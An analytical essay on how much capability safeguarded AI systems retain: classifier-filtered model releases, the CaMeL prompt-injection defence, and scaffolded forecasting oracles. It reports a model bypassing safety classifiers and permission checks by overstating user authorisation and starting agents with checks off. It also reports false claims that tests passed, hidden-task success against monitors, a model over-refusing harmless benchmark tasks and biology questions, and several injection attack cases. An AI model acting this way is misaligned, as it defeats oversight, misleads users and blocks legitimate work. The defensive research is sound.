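The best evidence about r comes from companies that release the same model under different restrictions. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) describes two versions with identical parameters. Fable 5, the public version, has classifiers for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, and attempts to copy the model or speed up the development of rival frontier models. Mythos 5 lacks the relevant safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected partners. In September, the company released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in the same way.

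When a classifier triggers in Anthropic's apps, a fallback model answers instead of Fable, and the app tells the user which model answered. For Fable 5, the fallback was Claude Opus 4.8. Developers who use Fable through Anthropic's API get a refusal unless they turn on the fallback.

According to Anthropic, Fable 5 scores about as well as Mythos 5 where the classifiers don't trigger and about as well as Opus 4.8 where they do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 models gives both versions' scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 difficult computing tasks in subjects such as physics simulation, engineering design and computational biology. Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 per cent and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9.

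METR's curve turns these scores into a rough value of r if we treat all the tasks as equally long:

r = [(0.558/0.442) / (0.609/0.391)]^(1/0.6) ≈ 0.70

The table gives the same calculation for both releases.

| Release | Fable's score | Mythos's score | Retained share (r) | Equivalent delay (D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 5, June 2026 | 42% | 45% | 0.82 | 1.2 months |
| Version 5.1, September 2026 | 55.8% | 60.9% | 0.70 | 2.0 months |

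These estimates are imprecise because each score has a standard error of up to two points. The true difference between the 5.1 versions could be anywhere from almost zero to about ten points, which corresponds to an r between 1 and 0.5. The tasks also vary in length, which would make the true r somewhat lower than the formula gives. The apparent fall in r between June and September is well within the error.

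The test does support the claim that a filtered system improves when its underlying model does. In under three months, Mythos gained 16 points and Fable gained 14. Fable 5.1, with its safeguards on, beat the unrestricted Mythos 5 by about 11 points, so on this test it was less than 12 weeks behind Anthropic's best model.

Falling back to Claude Opus 5 when the classifiers intervened probably preserved much of Fable 5.1's capability. Anthropic ran teams of Fable 5.1 agents on ProgramBench, where a model has to rebuild a program from its compiled form and documentation. The classifiers intervened at least once in 72 per cent of attempts, so fewer than a third would have finished if each intervention had ended the attempt. Instead, Opus 5 took over for the flagged turns, which were under 1 per cent of all turns, and Fable did the rest. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of ordinary computer use, Anthropic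 gave Fable 5.1 a zero wherever the safeguards intervened. It still scored 77.9 per cent, compared with 75.4 for Opus 5, and Anthropic thinks the zeros probably lowered its score.

Anthropic intends the loss of capability in the restricted fields. The classifiers triggered consistently on its tests of offensive cybersecurity, so the company describes Fable 5.1's performance there as nearly identical to that of the fallback model, Opus 4.8, and publishes no separate scores. Opus 4.8 was already available when Fable 5 came out on 9 June, so by the release of Fable 5.1 on 1 September the public version was at least 12 weeks behind in this field. The delay grows by a month for every month the fallback stays the same, as it would for a rival paradigm that had stopped improving. In biology, the fallback moved from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 between the two releases, so the public version gained some of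 the frontier's progress. A developer can therefore decide how far behind the public version should be in each field by choosing the fallback model.

The same calculation isn't yet possible for other companies' releases. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the public version of the model refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios reported in September that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber abilities. OpenAI's claim that Astra leads in cybersecurity therefore concerns skills that most customers can't use. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, put Claude Opus 5.5 at the top of its index in September with a score of 58, in a setting it labels "max with fallback". Calculating r would also require the same model's score with its safeguards off. Still, the highest-scoring model on a public index already had a wrapper around it, so a builder who adds a filter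 is often competing with products that have filters too.

### Who bears the loss

Safeguards aimed at others also hinder people with legitimate work in the restricted fields. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, complained that a "(sometimes comically) broad range" of biology questions sent users to Opus 4.8. He also pointed out that users of Fable 5 had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days, which may rule the model out for some confidential work.

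Part of this was a deliberate trade-off. Anthropic put the coverage of its classifiers first so that it could launch Fable 5 sooner, and planned to make them more precise afterwards. It accepted a lower r in the affected fields in return for a shorter delay L. At a four-month doubling time, two more months of work on the classifiers would have had to raise r by 41 per cent to be worth the wait. That gain was impossible for most users, who rarely triggered the classifiers, but it may well have been possible for biologists.

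Fable 5.1 reduced the burden somewhat. It lets everyone search source code for vulnerabilities, which mostly helps people defending their own software. It still blocks the same search in compiled programs, which Anthropic considers more useful to attackers, though the company accepts that some people have innocent reasons for it. Fable 5.1 blocks much less defensive programming than Fable 5 did, but more than Opus 5 does, because Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for a model with stronger cyber skills. If other developers do the same, filters could block a larger share of legitimate work with each more capable model, unless classifiers become more precise at least as quickly.

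Access programmes are meant to give vetted users what the public filter withholds. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.1 to approved life scientists. At launch, the model was not yet in the equivalent programme for security specialists, and Anthropic advised them to apply for fewer restrictions on Opus 5 in the meantime. The time such users spend on vetting and waiting counts towards L. A company can also build the unrestricted model into a product with a narrow purpose. Claude Security, which runs on Mythos 5.1, scans a customer's code and suggests repairs for a person to review. All of Anthropic's enterprise customers can use it, but without direct access to the model.

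Fallbacks also make independent testing harder. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, published by DeepLearning.AI, reports that several organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because they couldn't readily tell whether Fable or a weaker model had answered. On ProgramBench, Fable 5's fallback rate was 100 per cent. A tester who overlooks fallbacks will mix two models' scores and get r wrong. Developers who use Anthropic's automatic fallback can avoid this mistake because each response records whether a fallback occurred. They should report the fallback rate next to the score.

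### What a filter leaves unchanged

A filter changes what gets out of a system, but the model keeps the same abilities and tendencies. In one test, Mythos 5.1 turned known browser flaws into working exploits in 245 of 250 trials, compared with 131 for Opus 5. Fable 5.1 has the same parameters as Mythos 5.1, so only its safeguards prevent users from using that skill. These safeguards offer no protection if somebody steals the parameters. In June, Anthropic judged that a sophisticated state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's unrestricted biological abilities, for example through theft.

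The same holds for a model's tendency to deceive or to overstep its instructions. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it measured misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5 and expected Fable's to be similar because the underlying model was the same. Classifiers that look for dangerous subjects won't stop most of this behaviour. For example, if an agent never runs a program's tests but tells its user that they passed, the message contains nothing about weapons or hacking for a classifier to detect.

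Some of these tendencies affect the safeguards directly. While monitoring its staff's use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found the model working around safety classifiers and faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, it started other agents with their permission checks turned off. Such incidents occurred in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored outputs, and Anthropic found that the model was trying to finish the user's task, with no separate aim. A builder should still put the controls on tools and permissions where the model can't alter them.

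Developers can monitor behaviour as well as subject matter, but this takes more computing power. *Exstill* reports that OpenAI monitors all of Astra's tool use outside the company for signs of misalignment, and that OpenAI describes the computing power required as significant. The 1 per cent figure for Anthropic's classifiers is therefore a poor guide to how much computing power a wrapper needs to catch a misbehaving agent. Researchers also study control protocols, which are ways of getting useful work from a possibly untrustworthy model while monitoring it closely enough to prevent serious harm.

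Monitoring may also get harder as the component improves. Anthropic tests whether its models can carry out a hidden task on a computer system without a monitoring model noticing. Mythos Preview, an earlier model, succeeded in 15 per cent of attempts against a monitor based on Claude Opus 4.6. Against a newer, stronger monitor based on Opus 4.8, Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 22 per cent of attempts when it answered without first reasoning at length, and in 13.9 per cent when it did. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 was not significantly better at undermining oversight than Mythos Preview, but it had upgraded the monitor between the two tests, so a builder who keeps an old monitor around a new model can't rely on that conclusion.

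## Keeping untrusted data away from the model that plans

Every filter has to recognise harmful text, which attackers can disguise as ordinary text. A builder can rely less on filters by keeping outside text from reaching the part of the system that decides what to do. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced a design that does this, called CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning).

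CaMeL is a defence against prompt injection, in which an AI system follows instructions in a document or message as though its user had written them. A language model receives the user's request and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and it can mistake part of the material for a request. If an assistant opens a web page containing an instruction to forward the user's emails to a stranger, it may forward them. Anyone who can send the user a message, or edit a page that the assistant will visit, can try this. Developers train models to ignore such instructions, or mark outside text to help models distinguish it from the user's request. But as Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, these methods generally rely on learned behaviour and give no hard guarantee.

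Researchers often test defences on *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark of 97 realistic tasks such as making reservations, sending messages and paying bills. It plants hostile instructions in the data the agent reads and records whether the agent carries them out.

### How CaMeL works

CaMeL divides the work between a planner model, a reader model and an ordinary software interpreter. The planner receives the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, and writes a complete program for the task in a restricted form of Python. The interpreter runs the program and makes all the tool calls. The reader extracts information from untrusted text but has no tools. One frontier model can serve as both planner and reader.

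Suppose a user asks the system to send the budget to Bob, whose address is in Monday's meeting notes. The planner might write:

```
notes = find_file("Monday meeting notes")
address = ask_reader("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
budget = find_file("budget")
send_email(to=address, attachment=budget)
```

If an outsider adds a line to the notes telling AI assistants to delete the user's calendar, the calendar stays intact. The planner wrote the program before the system opened the notes, and it never receives them. The line might affect the reader's output, but the reader can't call a tool, and the program contains no step that deletes anything.

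The outsider could attack more effectively by planting a false address for Bob. The program would then run exactly as written and send the budget to the wrong person. To prevent this, the interpreter labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, it runs a policy, a short piece of code that allows or denies the call. A sensible policy here would allow the email only if the user supplied the address or the recipient already has access to the budget, so it would block the email to the false address.

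Unfortunately, the checks also reject Bob's real address if he has never had access to the file. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case, in which a program takes Bob's address from a chat channel and sends him a message. The paper's policy rejects the program even with no attacker present, because the address came from untrusted text.

CaMeL treats the model as a black box, as *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains, so a builder with ordinary paid access can use it. The interpreter and policies stay the same when the builder replaces the model. The delay L should therefore be short, since the builder mainly has to check that the new planner writes working programs.

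### What the restriction costs

Peters-Gill and colleagues ran five models with and without CaMeL on two benchmarks, MultiAgentDojo and AssetOpsBench. MultiAgentDojo is their version of AgentDojo, in which a lead agent passes parts of each task to specialised agents. Splitting the work this way barely affected the average success rate of unprotected models. AssetOpsBench consists of tasks in managing industrial equipment. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each model completed with no attack under way, and the retained share r, calculated from the drop with METR's curve, as for Fable and Mythos.

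| Model | MultiAgentDojo, plain | With CaMeL | r | AssetOpsBench, plain | With CaMeL | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1 | 84.4 | 0.35 | 88.4 | 67.0 | 0.11 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6 | 73.2 | 0.24 | 87.5 | 82.1 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4 | 38.1 | 0.05 | 81.2 | 64.3 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3 | 42.3 | 0.08 | 75.9 | 55.4 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8 | 13.4 | 0.22 | 64.3 | 20.5 | 0.04 |

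The loss of capability looks larger when measured by r than by the scores. On MultiAgentDojo, GPT-5.5 completed 85 per cent as many tasks with CaMeL as without it. But its failure rate doubled, which on METR's shallow curve corresponds to tasks about a quarter as long, or a delay of 8.3 months if the length of task that frontier models can complete doubles every four months. The conversion assumes that CaMeL makes every task somewhat harder. If it rules out some kinds of task and hardly affects the others, a builder should measure r separately for each kind.

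The samples are also small. Fable 5 often refused harmless tasks on MultiAgentDojo, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks, so the table includes only the 45 tasks without a refusal. The drop from 91.1 to 84.4 is a difference of three tasks.

These runs used no security policies, which would block some legitimate actions as well as attacks. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with policies on the original AgentDojo, using Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks. It completed 49 of the 97 tasks. The policies blocked at least 17 of the failed tasks, and in another 22 the program didn't do what the user wanted. The choice of policy can matter as much as the choice of model. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compared two policies on AgentDojo under a different enforcement system. The success rate was 83.7 per cent with only the benchmark's built-in defence, 62.5 per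 cent under one policy and 33.2 per cent under a stricter one.

That helps explain why published accounts of CaMeL disagree. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its task performance on AgentDojo as comparable to an undefended agent's, while *AgentSys* (2026) puts its success rate at 30 per cent. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) reports an average of 24.9 per cent across 15 open-weight models, compared with 59.4 per cent without CaMeL. Most of these models were small, and some could hardly write the programs. With Granite-4.2-8B, 68 per cent of attempts ended without a program that would run.

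CaMeL also uses many more tokens. Xu and colleagues measured 93,700 per task, compared with 28,000 for the unprotected agent, partly because CaMeL makes up to ten attempts to repair a faulty program. If prices halve every six months, a task with CaMeL will cost in about ten months what it costs without protection today. *AttriGuard* (2026) reports that with Gemini 2.5 Flash under attack, CaMeL raised input tokens elevenfold, output tokens 28-fold, and the average time per task from 11 seconds to 165. With Llama 3.3 70B, input tokens rose fourfold and output tokens sevenfold.

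In Xu and colleagues' own design, CapLite, the planner works before the system reads any data. It lists the actions that will change something, and fixed code allows each one only if its recipient, amount or destination appears in the user's request. CapLite used far fewer tokens, 17,100 per task, and completed slightly more tasks than CaMeL on average. But CaMeL did better with the models that wrote good programs, such as Gemma-4-12B, because a program can repeat steps and choose between them.

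### Whether newer models lose less

Peters-Gill and colleagues conclude that CaMeL tends to reduce performance less in stronger models. On one benchmark, r rises from 0.05 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to 0.24 for GPT-5.5, and on the other it rises from 0.23 to 0.49. But Fable 5 has the second-lowest r on AssetOpsBench, where it completed fewer tasks with CaMeL than GPT-4.1, released 14 months earlier, did without CaMeL.

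Xu and colleagues' results include older and newer models of similar size from Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight model family. The table gives success rates under attack without and with CaMeL, along with r, calculated as before.

| Approximate size | Older model | r | Newer model | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | Qwen3-4B: 25.6 → 22.1 | 0.72 | Qwen3.5-4B: 80.9 → 29.6 | 0.02 |
| 8 to 9 billion | Qwen3-8B: 36.1 → 24.6 | 0.40 | Qwen3.5-9B: 84.4 → 36.5 | 0.02 |
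| 32 to 35 billion | Qwen3-32B: 50.7 → 33.9 | 0.31 | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B: 77.9 → 47.5 | 0.10 |

At every size, the newer model did better under CaMeL, but the unprotected agent gained far more, and r fell. Perhaps the newer models had improved mostly at calling tools one step at a time, which CaMeL doesn't let them do. Xu and colleagues also switched off the models' extended reasoning, which may have hurt planning in particular.

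The Qwen models are well below the frontier, so the OpenAI comparison is probably the better guide to a system built on the strongest models, though it covers only one pair of models on two benchmarks. A builder can expect a new component to improve the system, but should measure r again before assuming that the gap to the frontier has stayed the same.

### Plans that depend on what the system reads

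Most of the failures that Peters-Gill and colleagues examined came from fixing the plan before seeing any data. An ordinary agent that finds a file missing can look elsewhere, while CaMeL can do so only if the planner anticipated the problem. In some cases, a specialised agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for other dates, and the program continued without detecting the mismatch. The worst case for CaMeL is a request such as "do what my manager asks in this email", where the planner can't write the steps because they are in the email.

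AgentDojo has few tasks that require planning along the way, which makes designs like CaMeL look better than they are. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested defences on tasks that require more such planning. Under attack, GPT-4o without a defence completed about half the tasks on both benchmarks. Most defences kept success above 50 per cent on AgentDojo, but on the new tasks every defence that used GPT-4o scored far below the undefended model.

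Operating a computer through its screen seems even less suited to advance planning, since an agent normally looks at the screen before each click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write a program with a branch for every situation it could foresee, such as a cookie notice or a browser that was already open. A vision model then reported what was on the screen, and the interpreter chose the matching branch. These programs averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and four branches on AgentDojo.

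In the paper's main result, the design keeps up to 57 per cent of a frontier model's performance on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks. That figure covers 109 tasks, apparently those that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without protection, and a task counted as done if any of five attempts succeeded. With a single attempt, the design kept 28 per cent. Using much smaller models instead of Claude to operate the screen made little difference, but the choice of planner mattered a lot. On a set of 17 tasks, GPT-5 was the best of nine planners, completing 12. Foerster and colleagues therefore expect the design to improve as reasoning models do.

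Better planners will help with situations that someone could foresee, but less with long research or programming tasks, where each step depends on the result of the last experiment. An AgentDojo program makes about five tool calls, so AgentDojo results are weak evidence about tasks that take a person twelve hours. If frontier models improve mainly at longer tasks that nobody could plan in advance, r will fall.

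A builder can regain some flexibility by letting the planner choose one step at a time while still hiding what the tools return. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, which works this way. When Foerster and colleagues adapted FIDES to computer use, it completed about as many tasks as their version of CaMeL. But FIDES sent the whole history to the planner at every step, so it used 29.6 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent, while CaMeL used 1.88 times as many.

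### What the structure guarantees

CaMeL's central guarantee is control-flow integrity, which means the system can take only the steps, in the orders, that the planner wrote from the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted data can't add a step, whatever it contains. This holds even if an attack manipulates the model that reads the data, so the guarantee also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. In Xu and colleagues' tests, 2,322 of 13,935 attacks succeeded against unprotected agents and 20 succeeded against CaMeL.

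The strongest models already resist the attacks in these benchmarks. On MultiAgentDojo, injected instructions succeeded 36.1 per cent of the time against unprotected GPT-4.1, 1.5 per cent against Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. On those figures, a builder who added CaMeL to GPT-5.5 would lose a good deal of capability for no measurable benefit, so the case for CaMeL depends on attackers who adapt. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large public competition in which attackers succeeded against every frontier model tested. I expect CaMeL's guarantee to be worth the lost capability for a system that can move money, but probably not for one that summarises web pages.

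Untrusted data can still influence which of the planned steps the system takes. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The plan included a step for closing cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the fake one and went to the attacker's site. Checking the page's code, or asking a second model, didn't reliably prevent this kind of attack. Policies are also harder to write for computer use, because a click at a given screen position could have almost any effect.

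The guarantee can fail when several protected agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a lead agent to send Julie a summary of job applicants, and planted an instruction in the applicant database. The lead agent's program pasted the summary into its request to a messaging agent. That agent's planner treated the whole request as trusted, so the agent emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Sending instructions and data between agents separately stopped every attack in the benchmark. This change lowered GPT-5.5's task success rate from 73.2 to 66.0 per cent and left Fable 5's unchanged.

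None of this protects the user from the planner. If the planner had harmful aims, it could write a harmful step into the program, and the interpreter would carry it out unless a policy forbade it. Many policies check only where a value came from. In Nikolaou and colleagues' system, anything the planner types directly into the program counts as trusted, so a stranger's address typed in by the planner would pass a check on its origin. A rule about who may read the file might still stop the email.

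Nikolaou and colleagues' extension adds rules about the program as a whole, such as requiring approval before the system disconnects a computer from the network. Software checks every path through the program before anything runs. In one test, the researchers told Claude Haiku 4.5 to skip the approval because time was short, and it wrote a program that did so. The extension caught all four unsafe programs of this kind, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught none. The researchers had chosen rules that CaMeL can't easily express, so the result doesn't show how often CaMeL would miss such programs in practice.

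Rules of this kind would also constrain a misaligned planner, but only against harms that somebody had thought to forbid. To catch other harms, a person or a monitoring model can read the program before it runs, which isn't possible with an agent that decides each step as it goes. It is easy to check the four-line program that emails Bob, but much harder to check a 213-line program with 40 branches, about half of which will never run.

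## Turning a frontier model into a question-answering system

CaMeL restricts what the planning model reads. A builder can also restrict what the whole system does, by having it answer questions and leaving every action to a person. Forecasting is a good task for studying such systems, because anyone can compare the predicted probabilities with what happened, and researchers have run the same models with and without a scaffold.

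The Astral Codex Ten blog post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking a system made by the startup FutureSearch how likely it was that the rate of common colds would halve by 2040. Within two minutes, the system had started three subagents (extra model calls that each research part of the question) and read 16 websites. After five minutes, it put the chance at 7 per cent, mainly because many things would all have to go right, including finding a defence against more than 200 viruses and getting people to use it.

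### From a question to a probability

*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system of this kind, built around GPT-4. The model splits the question into smaller ones and writes search queries for each. For an election, the queries might cover polls, campaign finances and the economy. Software fetches news articles, and a cheaper model discards the irrelevant ones and summarises the rest. GPT-4 then lists reasons why the event might or might not happen, weighs them, and checks its estimate against how often similar events have happened before. The system collects three forecasts from GPT-4 and three from a version fine-tuned on earlier AI forecasts that had beaten the human crowd. It then averages all six, giving less weight to extreme values.

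Researchers usually mark such forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability f and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (f − o)²

If a forecaster gives an 80 per cent chance of rain, the score is 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry. If it rains on four out of five such days, the average score is 0.16. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who always says 50 per cent gets 0.25.

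On 914 questions, GPT-4 alone scored 0.208, Halawi and colleagues' system scored 0.179, and the combined forecast of the human crowd scored 0.149 (lower is better). Without fine-tuning, the system scored 0.186, and without fine-tuning or news, it scored 0.206, so the news accounted for about two-thirds of the improvement over GPT-4 alone.

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a later system from the investment firm Bridgewater, built on OpenAI's o3. Ten agents research the question separately, each choosing its next search based on what it has found. A supervisor model looks for points where they disagree and runs more searches to settle them. It replaces the average of the ten forecasts only when it has high confidence in the change.

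The last step corrects the calibration. Language models tend to hedge towards 50 per cent, which Alur and colleagues think is probably a side effect of training on human preferences. Their system multiplies the logarithm of the odds by a fixed number:

log(p′/(1 − p′)) = √3 · log(p/(1 − p))

This changes a forecast of 70 per cent to 81 per cent and leaves a forecast of 50 per cent unchanged. The scaffold thus corrects a flaw inherited from the component, but it makes the forecast worse when the original is on the wrong side of 50 per cent.

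The table shows how the steps affected the score on 498 questions from ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark.

| Version of the system | Brier score |
|---|---|
| No search | 0.1230 |
| One forecast, with search | 0.1182 |
| Ten forecasts averaged, with search | 0.1140 |
| Supervisor added | 0.1125 |
| Complete system, with calibration | 0.1076 |

Superforecasters, people with outstanding records at forecasting, scored 0.1110 on the same questions, too close to the system's score to tell which was better. On 1,610 harder questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events, the system scored 0.1258 and the market price 0.1106. A weighted average of the two scored 0.106, better than either alone, so the system's forecasts contained some information that the price lacked.

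### Leaked answers

These tests used past events, so the results mean little if the model had learned the outcomes in training or could find them by searching. Halawi and colleagues used only questions that opened after their models' training data ended, and only articles published before the date of each simulated forecast. They also spaced those dates by each question's scheduled closing date, because the date it was settled could give a clue to the answer. A question like "Will this happen by June?" usually ends early only if the answer is yes.

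Search engines leak later information in ways that are hard to prevent. When Alur and colleagues asked one for information about the company Tapestry as of July 2024, it returned the share price from July 2025, taken from a live display on an old page. They estimated that 1.65 per cent of search results contained leaks. Removing every response that an automated judge had flagged changed the score only from 0.1159 to 0.1161. This is somewhat reassuring, but the judge had missed nine of the 25 leaks in a sample that people checked by hand.

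Some models also exploit leaks more than others. With OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, the system scored 0.1076 on the market questions and seemed to beat the market, but 17 per cent of its news queries had leaked information, affecting 57 per cent of the benchmark. A builder who replaces the model should repeat the leakage check, even if the search software hasn't changed.

The surest remedy is to ask about the future. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) accepts forecasts only on questions that nobody can answer yet. Alur and colleagues also tested their system on live markets, 64 of which closed within the test period. It scored 0.1002, compared with 0.1111 for the market price (lower is better), though 64 questions are too few to show that it was better than the market. Without search it scored 0.3609, much worse than answering 50 per cent every time.

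### How the systems compare with people

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, follows much the same steps as Halawi and colleagues' system. It was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction markets.

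The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to extrapolate to compare them with systems answering newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to measuring improving AI systems against a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the institute acknowledges the problem and plans a new round with superforecasters this autumn. Dominus (2026) also points out in *The Copier Line* that entrants receive the market price with each market question and could copy it. By 11 August, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters. At least 442 had done worse than the market price, and none had beaten it by more than luck could explain, given so many tests. A high rank on market questions is therefore weak evidence of independent judgement.

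On 5 September, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The people who enter the cup aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters, and Metaculus's paid professionals are harder to beat. *FutureEval Spring Results* compared ten of these professionals with the leading bots on 99 questions about events between January and May 2026, and the professionals did better. The best systems are probably close to the best people on questions that resolve within a few months, but no recent comparison has shown them to be equal.

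The cup also showed that a scaffold can take little work to build. The winner, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his bot, and beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. If others can adapt a scaffold to a new model that easily, the delay L for this kind of design could be only weeks.

### Separating the scaffold's gain from the model's

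A scaffolded system can improve because its builder wrote better software around the model or because somebody else trained a better model. To separate the two effects, a builder needs to test the old and new models on the same questions, each with and without the scaffold. Researchers seldom publish all four scores.

On the market questions, Alur and colleagues' system without its supervisor scored 0.1485 with GPT-4o and 0.1242 with the newer o3, while o3 on its own scored 0.1324 (lower is better). Switching from GPT-4o to o3 within the scaffold therefore improved the score by 0.024, and adding the scaffold to o3 improved it by 0.008. Even without the scaffold, o3 beat scaffolded GPT-4o by 0.016.

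A newer model didn't always improve the forecasts, however. GPT-5 came out after o3 but did worse in the same system, scoring 0.1412. Bridgewater used o3 by default, so perhaps the prompts suited it better. A builder who had upgraded to GPT-5 without testing it would have made the forecasts worse.

*AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's tournaments, concludes that good scaffolding is equivalent to about nine months of model progress. In autumn 2025, the five best scaffolded bots beat a simple bot by 5 to 11 points per question, while frontier models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, which implies a gain of six to twelve months. A typical scaffold probably adds less, because the top five in any contest are partly lucky. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* puts general-purpose models about six months behind specialised forecasters. If the lead is six months,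 a builder who takes six months to fit the scaffold to each new model would do no better than someone who used each new model without a scaffold on the day it came out.

Scaffolding can matter even more for tasks with many steps. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's best scores with two harnesses, the software that surrounds a model. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model writes. It scored 99.9 per cent with a harness that also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The higher-scoring run cost about $19,000, compared with about $26,000 for the other.

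OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar comparison for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the benchmark's public games.

| Model and games | Standard harness | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, official score | 7.8% | not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra, semi-private games | 62.7% | 99.9% |

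TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many people, and TNW's own earlier coverage, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8. Of that 92-point difference, 55 points separate the two models under the standard harness, and the other 37 come from changing Astra's harness.

OpenAI already uses both settings in its own products, so a safe design that does without them starts at a disadvantage. A builder might still do without them so that people can read whatever the model carries from one move to the next, as they can under the standard harness. The other harness preserves reasoning that even ARC Prize couldn't see. A builder who insisted on readable notes would give up the 37 points for safety, at least on these games.

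*AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system for mathematics in which a coordinating agent divides a problem among other agents that search the literature, write and run code, attempt proofs and review the results. Mathematicians normally steer the system as it works, but for testing, the team had it work alone on each problem for up to 48 hours and return one answer. In May 2026, it solved 23 of 48 problems (48 per cent) on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of research-level questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it is built on, had scored 19 per cent. This comparison is less clean because part of the gain came from extra computing. Epoch limits how many tokens a model can use when tested on its own, and the co-mathematician had no such limit.

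In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on Tier 4, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported (OpenAI rounds it to 98). The co-mathematician's 48 problems came from an older set, which Epoch replaced in June with a corrected set of 43 after finding errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. If Tier 4 had errors at the same rate, about 20 of the 48 problems were faulty. The co-mathematician missed 25, so faulty problems could explain much of the gap between the two scores, and nobody can tell from the scores how much the model improved.

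### Oracles, tools and agents

In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), the philosophers Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined limiting an AI to answering questions as a safety measure. They thought such an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but still potentially dangerous, since a very capable one could use its answers to manipulate its readers.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a more optimistic case the same year in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*. He wrote that a tool and an agent both work out which action would best serve some purpose, but an agent carries it out, while a tool explains the result and leaves the choice to the user. Google Maps, for example, suggests a route but doesn't drive the car. Karnofsky argued that very capable AI could work the same way, and that people could use it to learn how to make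 agents safe.

The independent writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that competition would push developers to turn tool AIs into agents. He reasoned that agents are faster and cheaper because they don't have to wait for a person, and that they give better answers because they learn which facts to look up, which calculations to run and which tools to use.

Existing scaffolds support Branwen's second reason. Alur and colleagues' system scored 0.1174 when the software ran a fixed round of three searches. The score improved to 0.1140 when the model could decide what to look up next, which accounted for more than a third of the total gain from searching. The supervisor is even clearer evidence, because it did worse than a plain average of the ten forecasts when it could only read them, and beat the average only when it could run its own searches. The co-mathematician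 gives the model much more freedom, since its agents write software, run it on cloud machines and delegate work to one another. In its test mode, it looks like an oracle from the outside, although a team of agents produces the answers.

The models in these scaffolds are usually agents already. OpenAI credits Astra's abilities partly to reinforcement learning and claims leading results in operating computers and browsing the web. An oracle built on Astra therefore inherits habits from agentic training, which Bengio's Scientist AI is meant to avoid. The forecasting results can't show how much capability a builder would lose without such training.

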